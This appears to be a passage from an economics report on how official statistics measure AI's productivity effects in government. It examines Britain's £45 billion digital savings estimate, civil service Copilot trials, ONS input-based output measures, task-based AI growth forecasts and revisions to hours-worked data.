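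"AI GDP" is less useful for this purpose because it has no breakdown by customer. It starts from the total computing in American data centres, so it includes free services that sales figures miss. The total includes the Pentagon's use of a model, along with everyone else's, provided the model runs in a data centre the estimates cover.

Brookings proposes an index of AI use that would come closer. AI companies already meter how many tokens each customer uses. They could report the totals by industry and region, without identifying anyone, and convert them to a common unit. Statisticians could then see whether public administration used more AI than, for example, law firms. But a ministry that runs models on its own classified servers would not appear in a supplier's records, and the index would count a million tokens used on a useless report the same as a million used to find a fault in an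 aircraft.

Coyle and Poquiz argue that statisticians should track tasks and outcomes in more detail, because conventional categories will not show AI's effects well. This approach would suit some defence work. A ministry could record, before and after it introduces an AI system, how long repairs take, how many of its aircraft are fit to fly, or how many analyst hours it takes to search a given area of imagery. These records would measure only part of what an armed force is for, and the ministry might keep many of them secret. But they would let statisticians test whether AI had improved at least some of the work, which no deflator can do.

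## Britain's £45 billion: official savings claims and what the statistics could confirm

Coyle and Poquiz want statisticians to track the tasks that AI changes. The British government has already used a task-based method to estimate that digital technology could bring the public sector savings and other benefits worth £45 billion a year. The estimate is based on work that AI might do in future rather than work it has already done. Ministers have quoted the figure often since January 2025, but official productivity statistics may never be able to show whether the gains were achieved.

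### Where the figure comes from

The *State of digital government review* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), put the benefits of fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year, or 4% to 7% of public sector spending.

In a written answer in April 2025, a minister divided the £45 billion into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud, which add up to £46 billion. Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) republishes the answer.

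Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, explained the method that month in a letter to the MPs who scrutinise DSIT. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, officials extrapolated an internal analysis of central government, the NHS and the police to the whole public sector. The £36 billion is the lower bound of their estimate, and the upper bound is £72 billion. These bounds probably explain the range of 4% to 7%, since adding £10 billion for online services and fraud gives £46 billion to £82 billion out of a total a little under £1.2 trillion.

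DSIT has not said how much of the £45 billion depends on AI. The £36 billion includes savings from simplifying processes as well as automating them, and some of the fraud savings might also come from AI. DSIT's Government Digital Service (GDS) has since published figures for AI and automation alone in the UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), a guide for officials making the case for digital projects. GDS estimates the potential gain at £13.6 billion in health, £7.5 billion in education, £2.6 billion in the police and £6.3 billion in the civil service. The total is £30 billion, two-thirds of the £45 billion.

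### From tasks to money

To estimate such gains, officials first decide how much of each job a machine could do. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports that officials' early work assumed 62% of what administrative assistants, the most junior civil service grade, do is routine. The article draws on documents that POLITICO obtained under freedom of information law.

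For its newer civil service estimate, GDS used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to identify more than 1.5 million tasks in 200,000 job descriptions. The model scored each task for how far current AI tools could automate it or help with it. GDS advises departments to estimate how long staff spend on such tasks and to value the time saved at average pay.

Suppose an official on £40,000 a year spends a fifth of the week summarising documents, and AI halves the time this takes. The official saves 10% of the week, worth £4,000 a year. For 1,000 such officials, the benefit is £4 million a year.

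The result assumes that the job description matches what the official really does, that checking the AI's summaries takes little time, and that an hour saved is worth what the official earns in an hour. National accounts make an assumption similar to the last one when they value government output at cost, but they apply it to hours the government has paid for, whereas GDS applies it to hours staff might save.

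GDS divides the £6.3 billion for the civil service into £1.1 billion of cost reductions and £5.2 billion of productivity gains. It says the £1.1 billion is 5.3% of salary spending, which implies a pay bill of about £20.8 billion. The full £6.3 billion is about 30% of that. To free that much time, the average civil servant would have to save about two and a quarter hours of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Clark's letter contained a similar figure, that AI could cut baseline spending by 31%.

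One of the published numbers must be wrong. GDS equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would make an hour of a civil servant's time worth £1,000. At £25 an hour, £5.2 billion would pay for about 208 million hours.

The government gave no date for achieving the £45 billion in savings and had not worked out what it would cost to achieve them. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She expected some easy gains, followed by many projects that might each need a year and a half of investment to save 1%.

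### How ministers have used it

A UK government press release in January 2025 said that public services were missing out on £45 billion in productivity savings, more than enough to run every primary school for a year. The comparison treats the whole sum as cash. But if AI saves a nurse half an hour, that frees money for schools only if the government stops paying the nurse for that time. In March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, spoke of "£45 billion savings in efficiency", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

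Ministers were more careful in written answers to Parliament, as recorded by Parallel Parliament. In May 2025, DSIT said that the figure included both benefits that release cash and benefits that do not. It declined to break the total down by type of benefit or by department. When a peer asked whether the Spring Statement or the official economic forecast had included the savings, the Treasury replied that the figure represented long-term potential and that the fiscal judgement was for the Office for Budget Responsibility to make.

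The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for the following years, did not include the £45 billion either. When an MP asked why, Treasury minister Darren Jones again called the figure a long-term estimate (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). The review instead required every department to deliver savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by the financial year ending 2029.

The government committed to much more investment in digital technology and AI. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, argues that the savings estimates helped to shape that decision. Her *Measuring up* (2026) also cites the 2026 Mais Lecture, in which the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, called AI a technology that could transform productivity across the whole economy.

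By May 2026 the government was calling the £45 billion "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). It had also changed its wording from "over" £45 billion to "up to" £45 billion.

### What staff saved in trials

The trial that ministers cite most often gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. Chambers reports in *Microsoft AI saves UK civil servants two weeks of work per year* that it ran from September to December 2024, and according to a UK government notice, 12 departments supplied data. Users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. GDS describes this both as nearly two working weeks a year for each person and as the time of 1,130 full-time staff, though the second figure works out at closer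 to two and a half weeks each.

In March 2026 the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine whether public money is well spent, wrote to the head of the Cabinet Office about the result. In the letter, House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), the chair asked how officials had arrived at the "curiously specific" 26 minutes, how they expected to turn the time saved into benefits, and whether they had allowed for the cost of licences, training and security.

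Self-reported time is weak evidence. Parker notes that people are poor at estimating how long their work takes, and that some studies of AI do not let respondents say that a task took longer.

The Department for Work and Pensions ran its own trial with 3,549 staff from October 2024 to March 2025. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day, and 73% of participants said the quality of their work had improved. Most participants worked in central offices rather than frontline jobs. In a separate trial, the Department for Business and Trade gave about 1,000 staff Copilot in late 2024. Staff liked the tool and wrote some documents faster with it, but the evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made them more productive.

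The civil service had 520,440 staff in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026). If all of them saved 26 minutes a day, the time would be worth about £1.2 billion a year, a fifth of the £6.3 billion that GDS thinks possible. If they saved 19 minutes, it would be worth £0.9 billion. These trials used the versions of Copilot available in 2024 and early 2025, so current systems may save much more time.

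Other governments' figures are just as hard to interpret. Pennsylvania's state government reported in 2025 that 175 employees who tried ChatGPT saved an average of 95 minutes on days when they used it, again by their own estimate. Only the cost of the licences would appear in US GDP, as with tutoring software in American schools.

### A freed half-hour in the accounts

Suppose a larger version of the claims office has 150 staff, each paid £40,000, who decide 15,000 claims a year. An AI assistant saves each of them half an hour of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which is a fifteenth of their time and equal to ten full-time posts. The assistant costs £400 a year per user, or £60,000 in total. The table shows three things the office might do with the time saved. For simplicity, it keeps the assistant's cost at £60,000 even if ten people leave.

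| What happens to the time | Spending | Output, if claims are counted | Productivity, if claims are counted | Output, if measured by inputs | Productivity, if measured by inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten posts go, same claims | −5.7% | 0 | +6.0% | −5.7% | 0 |
| All staff stay and decide more claims | +1.0% | +7.1% | +6.1% | +1.0% | 0 |
| All staff stay and take more care over each claim | +1.0% | 0 | −1.0% | +1.0% | 0 |

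If the extra care reduces mistakes, a quality adjustment could turn the −1.0% in the last row into a gain. But ONS's quarterly figures include no change in quality after 2023. Services measured by inputs have no quality adjustment, so an immigration office could make far better decisions without any change in its recorded productivity.

Parker gives the example of social work, where AI can transcribe conversations and reduce paperwork. Social workers hoped to spend the time saved with families, while some managers implied that social workers would get more cases. ONS measures most children's social care by activity, so heavier caseloads would tend to raise measured output, but longer visits would not. Parker warns that heavier caseloads might also drive people out of the profession.

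Only the first row of the table shows a cashable saving, meaning that the office spends less than before. Saving one person half an hour a day saves no cash, because the office still pays a full salary. A manager has to combine the half-hours of 15 people to remove one post. That is possible in a claims office, where anyone can pick up the next case, but not in a village school where one teacher takes one class. GDS tells officials to treat time savings as job cuts only in extreme cases, such as a chatbot that allows a call centre to close.

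A large cut in one budget may not be cashable for the whole organisation. GDS cites Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity that brought in an AI system and cut an annual cost of £500,000 to less than £30,000. GDS also says that advisers moved from the contact centre to the front line. If they kept their jobs, their pay moved to another budget and the charity did not save the full £470,000, though it may well be giving more advice.

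Cost reductions make up 17% of GDS's estimate for the civil service. If the same share applied to the £36 billion from automation, about £6 billion would be cashable. The true share could be higher or lower, since hospitals and schools are organised very differently from government offices.

Departments would struggle to prove even a cashable saving without knowing what the work cost beforehand. In October 2025 the Public Accounts Committee (2025) took evidence on a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. Central departments had spent an estimated £450 billion on day-to-day running costs in the previous financial year, but many did not know what each activity within a service cost. UK Parliament's *Government services*, the committee's own report, recommends making departments more clearly accountable for finding out. Better cost records would also help ONS,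 because it uses unit costs to weight the activities it counts.

### How big £45 billion is

British GDP is about £3 trillion a year, and public services account for about a fifth of it, or £600 billion. The £45 billion is therefore 1.5% of GDP and 7.5% of the cost of public services. The 7.5% is higher than DSIT's 4% to 7% because DSIT compares the savings with all public spending, including pensions, benefits and debt interest.

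The £6 billion from reducing fraud is mostly transfers, such as incorrect Universal Credit payments. Without it, the claimed savings are £40 billion, or 6.7% of the cost of public services.

Most of the savings would have to come from staff time. Pay is about half the cost of government output in the US. If the same is true in Britain, the public pay bill would be around £300 billion, and the £36 billion from automation would be 12% of it. Public employees, including nurses, teachers and soldiers, would have to save an average of nearly an hour a day. The office workers in the Copilot trial reported saving less than half that.

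Suppose the government achieves it anyway and spends £40 billion a year less with no loss of service. Inputs fall by 6.7% and true output does not change, so true productivity rises by 7.1%. But ONS measures about a third of public service output by inputs, and if the savings are spread evenly it would record a 6.7% fall in that third. Total measured output would fall by 2.2%, and measured productivity would rise by only 4.8%. Both productivity figures are the same if staff keep their jobs and use all the time saved for more work of the same kind.

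### How long it would take to see

ONS's latest estimate, published in November 2026, is that total public service productivity grew by 0.5% in 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9% to 2.9%. As with the health figures, the interval reflects past differences between the estimates from ONS's quarterly and annual methods.

ONS has already revised its central estimate of productivity growth in 2025 twice, from 0.6% in May 2026 to 0.9% in August and 0.5% in November. The November revision came mainly from new national accounts data, which raised input growth from 0.7% to 1.7% and output growth from 1.7% to 2.3%. ONS had also changed its deflator for social care from private and charitable providers, as it had already done for GPs.

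If the 4.8% gain arrived evenly over ten years, it would add about 0.5 percentage points a year, not much more than the cut of 0.4 points between August and November. How long the gain would take to detect depends on how the errors behave. If a new error of the same size arises each year and is never corrected, the margin for the total change grows with the square root of the number of years. After ten years it is 2.4 × √10, or 7.6 points, which is more than the gain itself. If the error affects only the latest figures and disappears when better data arrive, the margin stays at 2.4 points, and the gain exceeds it after about five years.

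| Time taken to achieve the savings | Measured gain a year | Years of data needed, if errors do not build up | Years of data needed, if errors build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.6 points | 2 | 3 |
| 5 years | 1.0 points | 3 | Never clearly visible |
| 10 years | 0.5 points | 5 | Never clearly visible |
| 20 years | 0.2 points | 10 | Never clearly visible |

The third column is the better guide to the error that ONS's interval describes, because accredited annual figures eventually replace the provisional ones. ONS did not publish the accredited figures for 2023 until March 2026. If ten years of savings began in 2026, the accredited figure for the fifth year, 2030, would probably appear in 2033.

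The gain would be easier to detect if staff used the time saved to do more work than if the government cut posts. Extra work would appear in output, where the margin of error for growth in 2025 is about 1.4 percentage points, while job cuts would appear in inputs, where it is about 2.3 points. The savings that matter most to the Treasury are cashable, so they would appear in inputs, the less certain of the two measures.

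All these calculations assume that statisticians know how productivity would have changed without AI. Public service productivity grew by 0.7% a year on average in the decade to 2019, and in 2025 it was still 2.9% below its 2019 level. If hospitals and schools recovered that loss without AI, measured productivity would rise by about 3%, well over half of what the £45 billion would add. The total would not show how much of a rise came from AI and how much from recovery, so a minister and an opponent could each use it to support their own explanation.

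The gain might also be much smaller than 4.8%. If departments turn 17% of the savings into lower spending and staff use the rest of the time for work that ONS does not count, measured productivity would rise by about 0.8% in total, excluding software costs. Over ten years, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which is below the smallest change ONS reports because it publishes growth to one decimal place.

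## Forecasts of AI-driven growth: how much the conventions could hide

Estimates of AI's effect on growth range from adding less than 0.1 percentage points a year to making whole economies grow by 30% a year. Government would produce part of any gain, and GDP would miss some of that part. How much it misses depends mainly on how much government output statisticians measure by its inputs. It also matters whether a forecaster is predicting actual output or the GDP figures that statisticians will publish.

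### Estimates built from tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published an influential early estimate in 2024, using this formula:

rise in TFP = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI is worth using × average cost saving × labour's share of value added

With Acemoglu's inputs, the formula gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put larger numbers into the same formula that year. In 2026 Anton Korinek, a co-author of the "AI GDP" paper, and four colleagues used a similar formula for three scenarios up to 2030. The table's figures come from *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a comparison by the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs.

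| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth using | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each task | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total rise in TFP | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
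| Rise a year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The table converts Korinek and colleagues' cost savings from logarithms to percentages. Their totals come from a fuller model, so multiplying these percentages does not reproduce the totals.

Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain ten times Acemoglu's using the same method. They assume that AI affects three times as much of GDP, is worth using for about twice as large a share of the affected tasks, and saves 50% more on each one. Acemoglu's inputs imply that, within ten years, AI will be worth using for tasks that make up less than 5% of GDP (0.20 × 0.23). In Korinek's extreme scenario, the figure is 30% by 2030.

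Acemoglu's figure looks low now that AI models are far more capable than in 2024, but it was still consistent with the productivity data in mid-2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve judge that AI's effect on aggregate US productivity has been small so far. They find that firms are adopting AI quickly, but most use it lightly or not at all.

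Other estimates fall between these two. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which surveys them for use in a climate model, cites a 2024 study by Filippucci and Schief that gives a range of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. The 2026 paper describes the existing estimates as generally conservative, because they rely on historical data that mostly treat AI as another kind of information technology.

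All the estimates in the table start from shares of total GDP, so a civil servant's tasks count the same way as an insurance clerk's. They are forecasts of true productivity and include savings in government that the US accounts would not record.

### Official forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces economic forecasts for the US Congress, expects AI to have a small effect on growth. Its February 2026 outlook has AI adding 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth up to 2036, according to AEI, a think tank. Fortune (2026) reports the same forecast as output 1% higher in 2036 than without AI. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) forecasts average total growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, partly because the labour force will grow slowly. The Trump administration expects 3.0%. CBO (2026) based its forecast on economic developments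 up to 3 December 2025, so it does not reflect the models released since or the 4.3% growth in the third quarter of 2026.

CBO forecasts GDP as BEA records it. Its measure of potential TFP covers only the nonfarm business sector, which excludes government (CBO 2025). CBO also follows BEA's reasoning about federal staff in its January forecast, attributing part of the output lost in the 2025 shutdown to federal workers providing fewer services (CBO 2026).

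Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has been cautious too. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, has productivity growth rising from 0.7% in 2027 to 1.1% in 2031, with much of the rise coming from falling energy prices. The OBR kept its assumption that TFP growth will reach 0.8% in 2030. In the 50-year projections in its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), TFP growth then rises to 1% over ten years, as the effects of Brexit fade and those of AI grow. AI therefore adds less than 0.2 percentage points to TFP growth after 2030 in these projections.

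The OBR's upper estimate is much larger. AllMind's news summary *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* reports that the OBR thinks AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth over the next decade, mostly in the second half. The OBR analysed AI in an annex to its *Forecasting productivity* (2025).

The OBR also forecasts recorded figures, in this case those of the ONS. To look for early signs of AI, it compares growth in output per worker across industries. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, output per worker grew by 7.6% a year in information and communication and by 3.7% in professional and scientific services. In public administration and defence, growth slowed from 3.2% to 1.5%, and in education output per worker fell by 1.7% a year.

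These industry figures are a poor guide to whether AI is helping government. Where statisticians measure a service by its inputs, measured output per worker changes only if the mix of staff or the amount of equipment and other inputs per worker changes. An AI tool that helps an official decide more cases does not raise it. The OBR is also cautious about the private-sector figures, because growth picked up in hotels and restaurants too, where AI probably matters less for now.

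### Scenarios of 30% growth

AI researchers and economists sometimes call AI "transformative" if its economic effect would be comparable to the industrial revolution's. A common threshold is growth of about 30% a year, which would double the size of an economy in about two years and eight months.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios ranging from gains like those in the table to explosive growth. One is based on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. In this scenario, world growth rises from 2.07% in 2026 to 15% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. In another scenario, machines become perfect substitutes for workers, wages collapse, and growth settles at 18% a year.

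The growth models behind such scenarios differ on how far AI can replace people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes work by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in which machines take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth can accelerate sharply if AI can replace people in nearly every task, but if some essential tasks still need people, those tasks become a bottleneck, and making everything else cheaper adds less and less. The same review says that Davidson (2026) found the conditions for explosive growth from automated AI research to be demanding.

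Theorists use these models to describe what an economy could actually produce. They usually don't include a separate government sector whose output equals its inputs, as BEA does, so checking a 30% scenario against published GDP requires an adjustment for government.

### The hidden-growth formula

Call s the share of GDP that statisticians measure by its inputs, and p the true growth of productivity in those services. If staff and other inputs stay constant, statisticians record no growth in these services, but true output grows by p. GDP growth is an average of growth across the economy, weighted by each part's share, so

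hidden growth = s × p

The gap is nearly the same if inputs change. If inputs grow by 2%, statisticians record output growth of 2%, but true output grows by about 2% + p, so the gap is still about p.

British government consumption was 21% of GDP in 2025, according to the OBR. ONS measures about a third of public service output by inputs, so s, the share of GDP measured this way, is about 7%. If true productivity in that third rose by 3% a year, official figures would understate British GDP growth by 0.07 × 3%, or about 0.2 percentage points. BEA measures almost all US government output by inputs, so s is about 14%, and the same productivity growth would lead official figures to understate US GDP growth by about 0.4 points.

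That assumes output grows by 3% relative to all of government's costs. If AI instead replaced 3% of staff each year with no loss of service, the American gap would be about 0.2 points, because pay is only about half of those costs.

British GDP could miss more than 0.2 points of growth, because it also leaves out quality adjustments. Suppose productivity rises by 3% in every public service, and in the two-thirds whose activity ONS counts, the whole gain comes as better results for the same number of patients, pupils or claims. GDP would record none of the productivity gain, and the gap would be 0.21 × 3%, or about 0.6 points. The table shows how the gap grows with p, in percentage points of annual GDP growth.

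| True productivity growth a year | UK: gains in counted services are extra activity | UK: gains in counted services are better quality | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 |

The first row uses the average rate at which British public service productivity grew in the decade to 2019. The £45 billion of digital savings would produce roughly the same rate if they arrived evenly over ten years. Growth of 3% a year would be more than four times as fast. After ten years at 3%, American GDP would be about 4% higher than the published figure, and British GDP would be about 2% higher if the services whose output is counted improved by doing more.

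If AI raises productivity equally in every part of the economy, GDP misses about 14% of the gain in the US and at least 7% in Britain, whatever the size of the gain. For example, if the gain were 6.8% over ten years, as Aghion and Bunel estimate, American GDP figures would show just under 6%. Checking the estimate against TFP in private business would avoid this problem, because that measure leaves government out.

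If the whole 1% gain in GDP that CBO forecasts by 2036 comes from nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP, their productivity rises by about 1.3%. If government productivity rose as much, measured GDP would be only about 0.2% too low by 2036, which is less than 0.02 points of growth a year. If the OBR's upper estimate of 0.8 points were a forecast of true growth, about 0.74 points would appear in the British figures.

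### What happens if the private economy grows by 30%

Suppose that the private economy grows by 30% in a year, and that government, which is 15% of GDP and measured by inputs, keeps the same staff. Recorded growth is then

0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 0% = 25.5%

If government services also became 30% more productive, true growth would be 30%, which is 4.5 points more than the accounts would record. If government services did not improve at all, the recorded 25.5% would be correct. For recorded GDP to grow by 30%, the private economy would have to grow by about 35%, so a 30% threshold is harder to reach in the published figures than in true output.

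In later years the gap depends on government's share of GDP, which depends on wages. Government has to pay its staff roughly what they could earn elsewhere. If wages rise as fast as private output, the cost of the same staff rises by 30% a year too, and government remains 15% of GDP even though its recorded volume never changes. If wages stay flat, government soon becomes a small part of a much larger economy. The table assumes that the government keeps the same staff and that its other costs follow wages.

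| Real wages | Government's share after 5 years | Recorded growth in the next year | Government's share after 10 years | Recorded growth in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise 30% a year | 15% | 25.5% | 15% | 25.5% |
| Rise 15% a year | 8.7% | 27.4% | 4.9% | 28.5% |
| Do not change | 4.5% | 28.6% | 1.3% | 29.6% |
| Fall 10% a year | 2.7% | 29.2% | 0.4% | 29.9% |

The input method therefore misses the most growth when wages rise quickly. If wages rose by 30% a year, recorded GDP would be 9.7 times its starting level after ten years. True output would be 13.8 times its starting level if government services had improved as fast as everything else. If wages collapsed, statisticians would miss almost no growth after a few years, because government would make up very little of GDP. Economists disagree about which path is more likely, and Korinek and Suh (2024) model scenarios in which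 wages rise, stagnate or collapse.

The OBR's 50-year projections contain a slower version of the first row. The OBR expects health spending to rise from 8% of GDP in the financial year ending 2031 to 13% in the year ending 2076. This is partly because the population is ageing and partly because the OBR assumes productivity will grow more slowly in health care than in the rest of the economy. Hospitals have to match pay elsewhere even if their staff treat no more patients than before, an effect economists call cost disease, after work by William Baumol. Without these extra cost pressures, for instance because technology makes health care more productive, the OBR expects health spending to reach only about 9% of GDP.

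Recorded government output also depends on how much governments choose to spend. The OBR's projections hold spending on services such as transport and public order at 11% of GDP. If a government did the same in the economy growing 30% a year while wages stayed flat, it would have to buy 30% more labour and other inputs each year. Statisticians would count those inputs as output, so recorded growth would be 30% whether or not anyone needed the extra staff. Buying AI could raise recorded growth further, because a small budget buys a huge volume of inputs when their price collapses, as in the defence example.

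The input method could also mislead economists who are trying to tell explosive growth from growth held back by bottlenecks. In the data, a bottleneck looks like a large sector whose output never rises and whose cost keeps pace with everyone else's income. Because the method equates output with inputs, government would look like this even if AI had doubled what its staff could do.

### Why a constant error cannot explain a change in growth

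An economist who thinks growth has been disappointing might blame it on poor measurement of government. There is a strong objection to this. If productivity in input-measured services had always grown by 3% a year, British growth would always have been understated by 0.2 points. It would be too low before a slowdown and too low after it by the same amount, so the published figures would still show the right change. The error changes only if one of its two parts changes:

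change in hidden growth ≈ s × change in p + p × change in s

The second term is small in practice. British government consumption rose from 19.5% of GDP in 2019 to 21% in 2025, which raised s by about half a percentage point. Even with p at 3%, that adds less than 0.02 points to hidden growth. The first term would add a full percentage point only if p, the true annual productivity growth in input-measured services, rose by about 14 percentage points in Britain or 7 in the US.

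The objection works well against attempts to explain past slowdowns this way, because nobody has shown that government productivity accelerated when recorded growth fell. It is weaker for AI, which could well change p. If productivity growth in American government rose from zero to 3% a year as agencies adopted AI, the accounts would miss 0.4 points of acceleration. Once p settled at 3%, recorded growth would still be 0.4 points too low each year, but the error would be constant and would no longer distort comparisons of growth from one year to the next.

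The error could also vary with the timing of AI's benefits. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe a productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend heavily on training and reorganisation that statisticians do not count as investment. Measured productivity dips, then rises later when the spending increases output.

If an office's output is measured by its inputs, the accounts would show neither the dip nor the rise. Suppose its 100 staff normally decide 10,000 claims a year. In the first year with AI, ten of them work full-time on redesigning the process, and the office decides 9,000 claims. In the second year it decides 11,500. The number of claims decided falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, but the input measure does not change in either year. The input measure is arguably better in the first year, because the ten staff were producing something useful, but it misses the whole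 gain in the second.

Coyle and Poquiz say that measured output could fall in the short run while people become better off, because AI removes slow, labour-intensive steps that used to count as production. This would also change the measurement error. They add that adjustments across the wider economy could eventually raise output.

### Larger errors in counting hours

In 2026 the ONS corrected British productivity by three times the 0.2 points that the input method might hide. For many years it had measured hours worked with the Labour Force Survey, a household survey that increasingly overstated average hours. According to the OBR, the survey implied for several years that full-time employees took less holiday than the legal minimum.

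ONS's *Component approach to measuring labour productivity, UK* sets out the new method, which matches hours to employers' reports and adjusts separately for holidays, sickness, bank holidays and overtime. The method assumes that workers take their full holiday entitlement, which the OBR calls a strong assumption. Total hours worked in 2024 were 11.1% above their 1997 to 2007 average on the new figures, compared with 18.5% on the old ones.

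Taylor (2026) reports in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* that estimated growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2019 rose from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. Services whose output is measured by inputs could have hidden 0.6 percentage points of growth a year only if their true productivity had been growing by almost 9% a year.

This correction changes the measured growth of output per hour because the overestimate of hours kept increasing. If the survey had overstated hours by 5% every year, output per hour would have been about 5% too low, but its growth would have been right.

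The revision also had almost no effect on GDP, because it concerned hours worked rather than output. Output per worker is now estimated to have grown by 0.7% a year between 2010 and 2024, instead of 0.6%. The OBR points out that output per worker is what matters for average earnings and tax revenue. Hidden growth in government output, by contrast, lowers measured GDP and every measure of productivity that uses it.

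Counts of workers can be as unreliable as counts of hours. In *UK national productivity trends*, Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026) compare output per worker using the Labour Force Survey and using tax records. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, output per worker grew by 0.3% in total on the survey figures and by 2.8% on the tax records, or about 0.2% and 1.6% a year. The three economists attribute the gap to the survey's sampling problems and consider the tax records more accurate.

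The difference is 1.4 points a year, about seven times the growth hidden by the input method at 3%. The difference may not last, though. The OBR compared a similar pair of output-per-hour measures and found equally weak growth in both since the pandemic, although they took very different paths. The measure that has grown faster recently may only be catching up.

Labour figures are also central to the American debate about AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Luck, uses data up to early 2026 and attributes the entire measured pickup in US productivity to slower growth in labour input. A separate productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment, grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026. These figures cover business, so faster productivity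 growth in government would not have changed them.

According to Taylor, British output per hour, measured by the new method, grew by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. To estimate how much of that came from AI, an economist would have to separate AI's effect from errors in the labour data and ordinary cyclical swings. The input method's effect on the total would be small compared with these unless productivity in government were rising very fast.

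ONS could correct its figures for hours worked because employers and tax offices hold independent records of the same workers, but it has no second record of what the Ministry of Defence or the immigration service produced. If AI raised their output, nobody could revise the figures later unless ONS or the departments had begun counting the work before AI was introduced.
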